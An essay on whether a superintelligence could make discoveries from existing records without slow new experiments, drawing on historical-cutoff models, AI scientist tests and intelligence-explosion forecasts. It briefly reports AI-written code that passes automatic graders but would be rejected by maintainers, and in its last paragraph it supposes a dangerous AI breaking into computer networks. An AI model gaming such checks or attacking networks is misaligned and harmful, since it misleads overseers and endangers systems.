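A superintelligence can also have enough data to answer a question but too little computing power to work out the answer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, points out that cryptography relies on problems whose answers follow from the available data but would take impossibly long to compute. The essay adds that a mind that knows nothing can't be superintelligent, because good guesses depend on knowledge it must first learn or inherit. This second objection is strong against the webcam example but weak against a superintelligence that has read the scientific literature, which would start with centuries of experimental results.

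### What the identification results support

Kelly is right about any question whose answer the available data and assumptions don't determine. A superintelligence might list every model that fits them and calculate the exact range of possible effects, but it could not be certain which model was true.

A superintelligence could still make a good guess, because its prior odds might already strongly favor the true model. A system that understood chemistry deeply might judge that a new drug was 95% likely to damage the liver, and be right about 95% of such drugs. It could check its accuracy on drugs that people had already tested, much as Chetty and colleagues used 37 trials to estimate the error for an untested job-training program. For a completely new kind of drug, it could not know from the records alone how far to trust its judgment.

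The literature also contains evidence that nobody has put together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some papers reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and others that blood flows poorly in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which makes the fingers turn cold and white. Almost nobody had connected the two findings. He suggested fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial published in 1989 supported the idea for some patients. Amodei's example is CRISPR, a bacterial defense system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

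An AI could search laws, school admission rules and hospital records for unused natural experiments in the same way. A large search would need strict checks, because a test that wrongly passes 5% of worthless candidates would pass about 500 out of 10,000. The AI would also need to know how each law worked, to judge whether it affected people's health only through the treatment being studied.

When passive observation can't reveal cause and effect, a few well-chosen experiments may be enough. Ten trials revealed all 100 possible wires on Emadi's control panel. But Kelly's main concern is how long each experiment takes, not how many are needed.

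### Can an AI repeat old discoveries?

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of what an AI could discover from a fixed record. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train it only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Most of the clues were available by then. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's law of gravity, and Einstein had published special relativity, his earlier theory of space and time, in 1905.

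Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little data to find the theory by generalizing from observations and needed abduction, which means inventing a hypothesis to explain them. Zahavy thinks that a language model could work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions but could not come up with the assumptions themselves. If he is right about Einstein, physicists in 1911 lacked ideas rather than data. That would support Yudkowsky's view of what a better mind could do, even though Zahavy doubts that language models are such minds.

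Passing the test would not show that experiments are unnecessary. Hassabis chose a discovery that we already know took little new data. The same 1911 library could not have revealed that most galaxies are moving away from us, because astronomers only began measuring galaxies' speeds in 1912. Even if a model proposed general relativity, we would still need evidence like the 1919 eclipse observations to show that the theory was better than its rivals.

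Early attempts at such tests have not come close to succeeding. *Can AI Achieve "Einstein-Style" Scientific Breakthroughs?* (Zhang 2026, in Chinese) describes Machina Mirabilis, a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on pre-1900 text. Hla told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to the modern photon, but it mostly failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics writing. Hla also gave it the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, so even a success there would have depended partly on hindsight.

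In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They tested whether models like it could learn to program, although their training text predated digital computers. Given example programs and 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few. Every correct answer was a single simple line or a small change to an example. For the best one, talkie was given a program that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it reversed the shift by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

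Success in such tests is hard to interpret because later knowledge leaks into the training text, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. The model talkie learned about the United Nations, which was founded in 1945. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures such leaks with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that can answer questions about events after its cutoff was probably trained on some later text. Telling a modern model to forget later events doesn't avoid the problem, because such instructions don't reliably remove the knowledge, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes.

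Failures by talkie are just as hard to interpret, and show little about how much evidence the 1930 record contained. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The model is also tiny by current standards, and modern models of its size don't make great discoveries either. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect enough old text to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would still be far weaker than today's best models.

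### How the answer differs between fields

Mathematics needs no observations of the world, so Kelly's argument hardly applies to it. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and AI has since solved much more famous problems.

**Software and AI research** depend on experiments, but these run on computers. A researcher can train two models that differ in a single setting, so nothing else confounds the comparison, and can repeat it as often as the computing budget allows. Measuring the right thing is harder. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites evidence that software maintainers would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic graders of SWE-bench, a test of programming ability.

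Physics involves both calculating and working out which theory is true, and AI is already very good at calculating. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports on a Yale-led team that examined 250 AI answers marked wrong in physics tests. Only 12 contained real physics errors, and scores rose to as much as 94% after the team fixed the tests. But if two theories predict the same results for everything measured so far, correct calculations can't show which one describes the world.

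Medicine needs slower experiments. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, while specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, and UA.News reported that about 11% of the designs bound. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory would have to test 26 for a 95% chance of at least one success. A laboratory could test that many quickly, but the models could not predict exactly which designs would work.

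Binding a target is also only an early step toward a useful drug. In September 2026 Insilico Medicine gave its AI-discovered drug for lung scarring to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years, even if all goes well.

Better drugs could shorten some trials. Amodei argues that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the recovery rate from 40% to 45%, a trial needs about 1,500 patients per group, while fewer than 25 per group are enough for a rise from 40% to 80%. But a small trial can miss rare side effects, and no trial can show within a month whether a drug is safe to take for ten years.

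Societies may be the hardest case. Companies can run randomized tests on their customers, as Facebook's advertisers do, but no government can try two interest rates on identical copies of its economy. People also change their behavior when they learn of a policy, so old records may describe mechanisms that no longer hold. Reed adds that many people don't know what they would buy or support until they face the decision, so some of the necessary information doesn't exist before then. A superintelligence could make good guesses from similar past choices, so his point is strongest for products and policies unlike anything people have seen.

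### AI systems that choose their own experiments

The British research funder ARIA built Albert, a system in which several copies of a language model divide the work of a scientist. One explores, one proposes hypotheses, one chooses which to test and one runs the experiment. In ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Albert had up to 24 hours to investigate each of five simulated worlds, with three to six instruments in each. Every world had about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth, so Albert could not recall the answers from memory.

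| Simulated world | Albert with GPT-5.5 | Albert with Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relationships | All but one | All |
| Chemistry | All five laws | Two |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most three in each | At most three in each |

Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months, and newer models have since replaced both. The results show that language models can find laws that nobody has written down, if they can intervene. However, ARIA scored generously, counting only the best of three attempts and not penalizing false laws. The worlds also had no unobservable variables, so Albert never faced the hidden common causes that make real causal questions difficult.

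In another test, Albert had to mix 40 ingredients into the best possible material while paying for every experiment. ARIA let some versions write their own analysis programs or keep notes on good strategies from earlier runs. Neither helped much, and some of the programs took so long to write and debug that they slowed the search.

### How fast could an intelligence explosion be?

In an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems, which then build still better ones. Most of the experiments this requires run on computers, so the limits of passive observation give little reason to expect the process to be slow. Computing power might still limit it, since each experiment uses some. The larger disagreement is about how soon an AI that excelled at AI research would also excel at everything else.

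Reed describes several people who expect this to happen quickly. *AI 2027*, a forecast of AI progress, predicts that within a year of fully automating programming, AI would be vastly better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In the most extreme version, AI would produce centuries' worth of new technology in months, weeks or days.

Reed thinks that AI systems mostly get good at what they can practice. He compares learning negotiation or how to run a company from text, which is mainly commentary, to learning chess from commentary instead of games. An AI that improved itself inside a data center would keep doing better on its own tests but couldn't tell whether it was becoming more useful outside. He therefore expects broad superintelligence to arrive only as companies use AI throughout the economy and collect the results.

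An AI could instead learn very quickly once it was released, and so need only brief contact with the world. Reed replies that researchers could not tell which learning method was best without testing the methods on a wide range of real problems. This is plausible, but he probably underestimates the existing record, which includes trial reports, court files and the results of many business decisions, as well as commentary. How far skills learned in one field carry over to others is an empirical question, and Reed's main evidence is how uneven AI abilities have been so far.

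A simple calculation shows why the number of experiments matters so much. Suppose a project needs W years of thinking and n experiments that must happen one after another, each lasting d years. If AI makes the thinking s times as fast, the project takes

T = W/s + n × d

A project that needs six years of thinking and eight half-year experiments, run one after another, takes ten years. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would finish it in about four years. If the AI also chose its experiments so well that two were enough, it would finish in just over one year. Millions of copies could run many experiments in parallel, but any experiment that depended on another's result would still have to wait for it.

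Amodei's forecast for biology is broadly similar. He expects powerful AI to achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, and is very skeptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one. Faster progress would require experiments to be quicker as well as fewer. Robots could run laboratories day and night, and simulations could replace some tests once enough real measurements had shown them to be accurate. Nobody knows how much faster progress could become, because nobody has yet applied anything like that much intelligence to designing experiments.

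The slowness of medical experiments would also offer little protection from an AI that was dangerous in other ways. It would need to understand software to break into computer networks, for example, and it could test its methods as fast as the computers ran.
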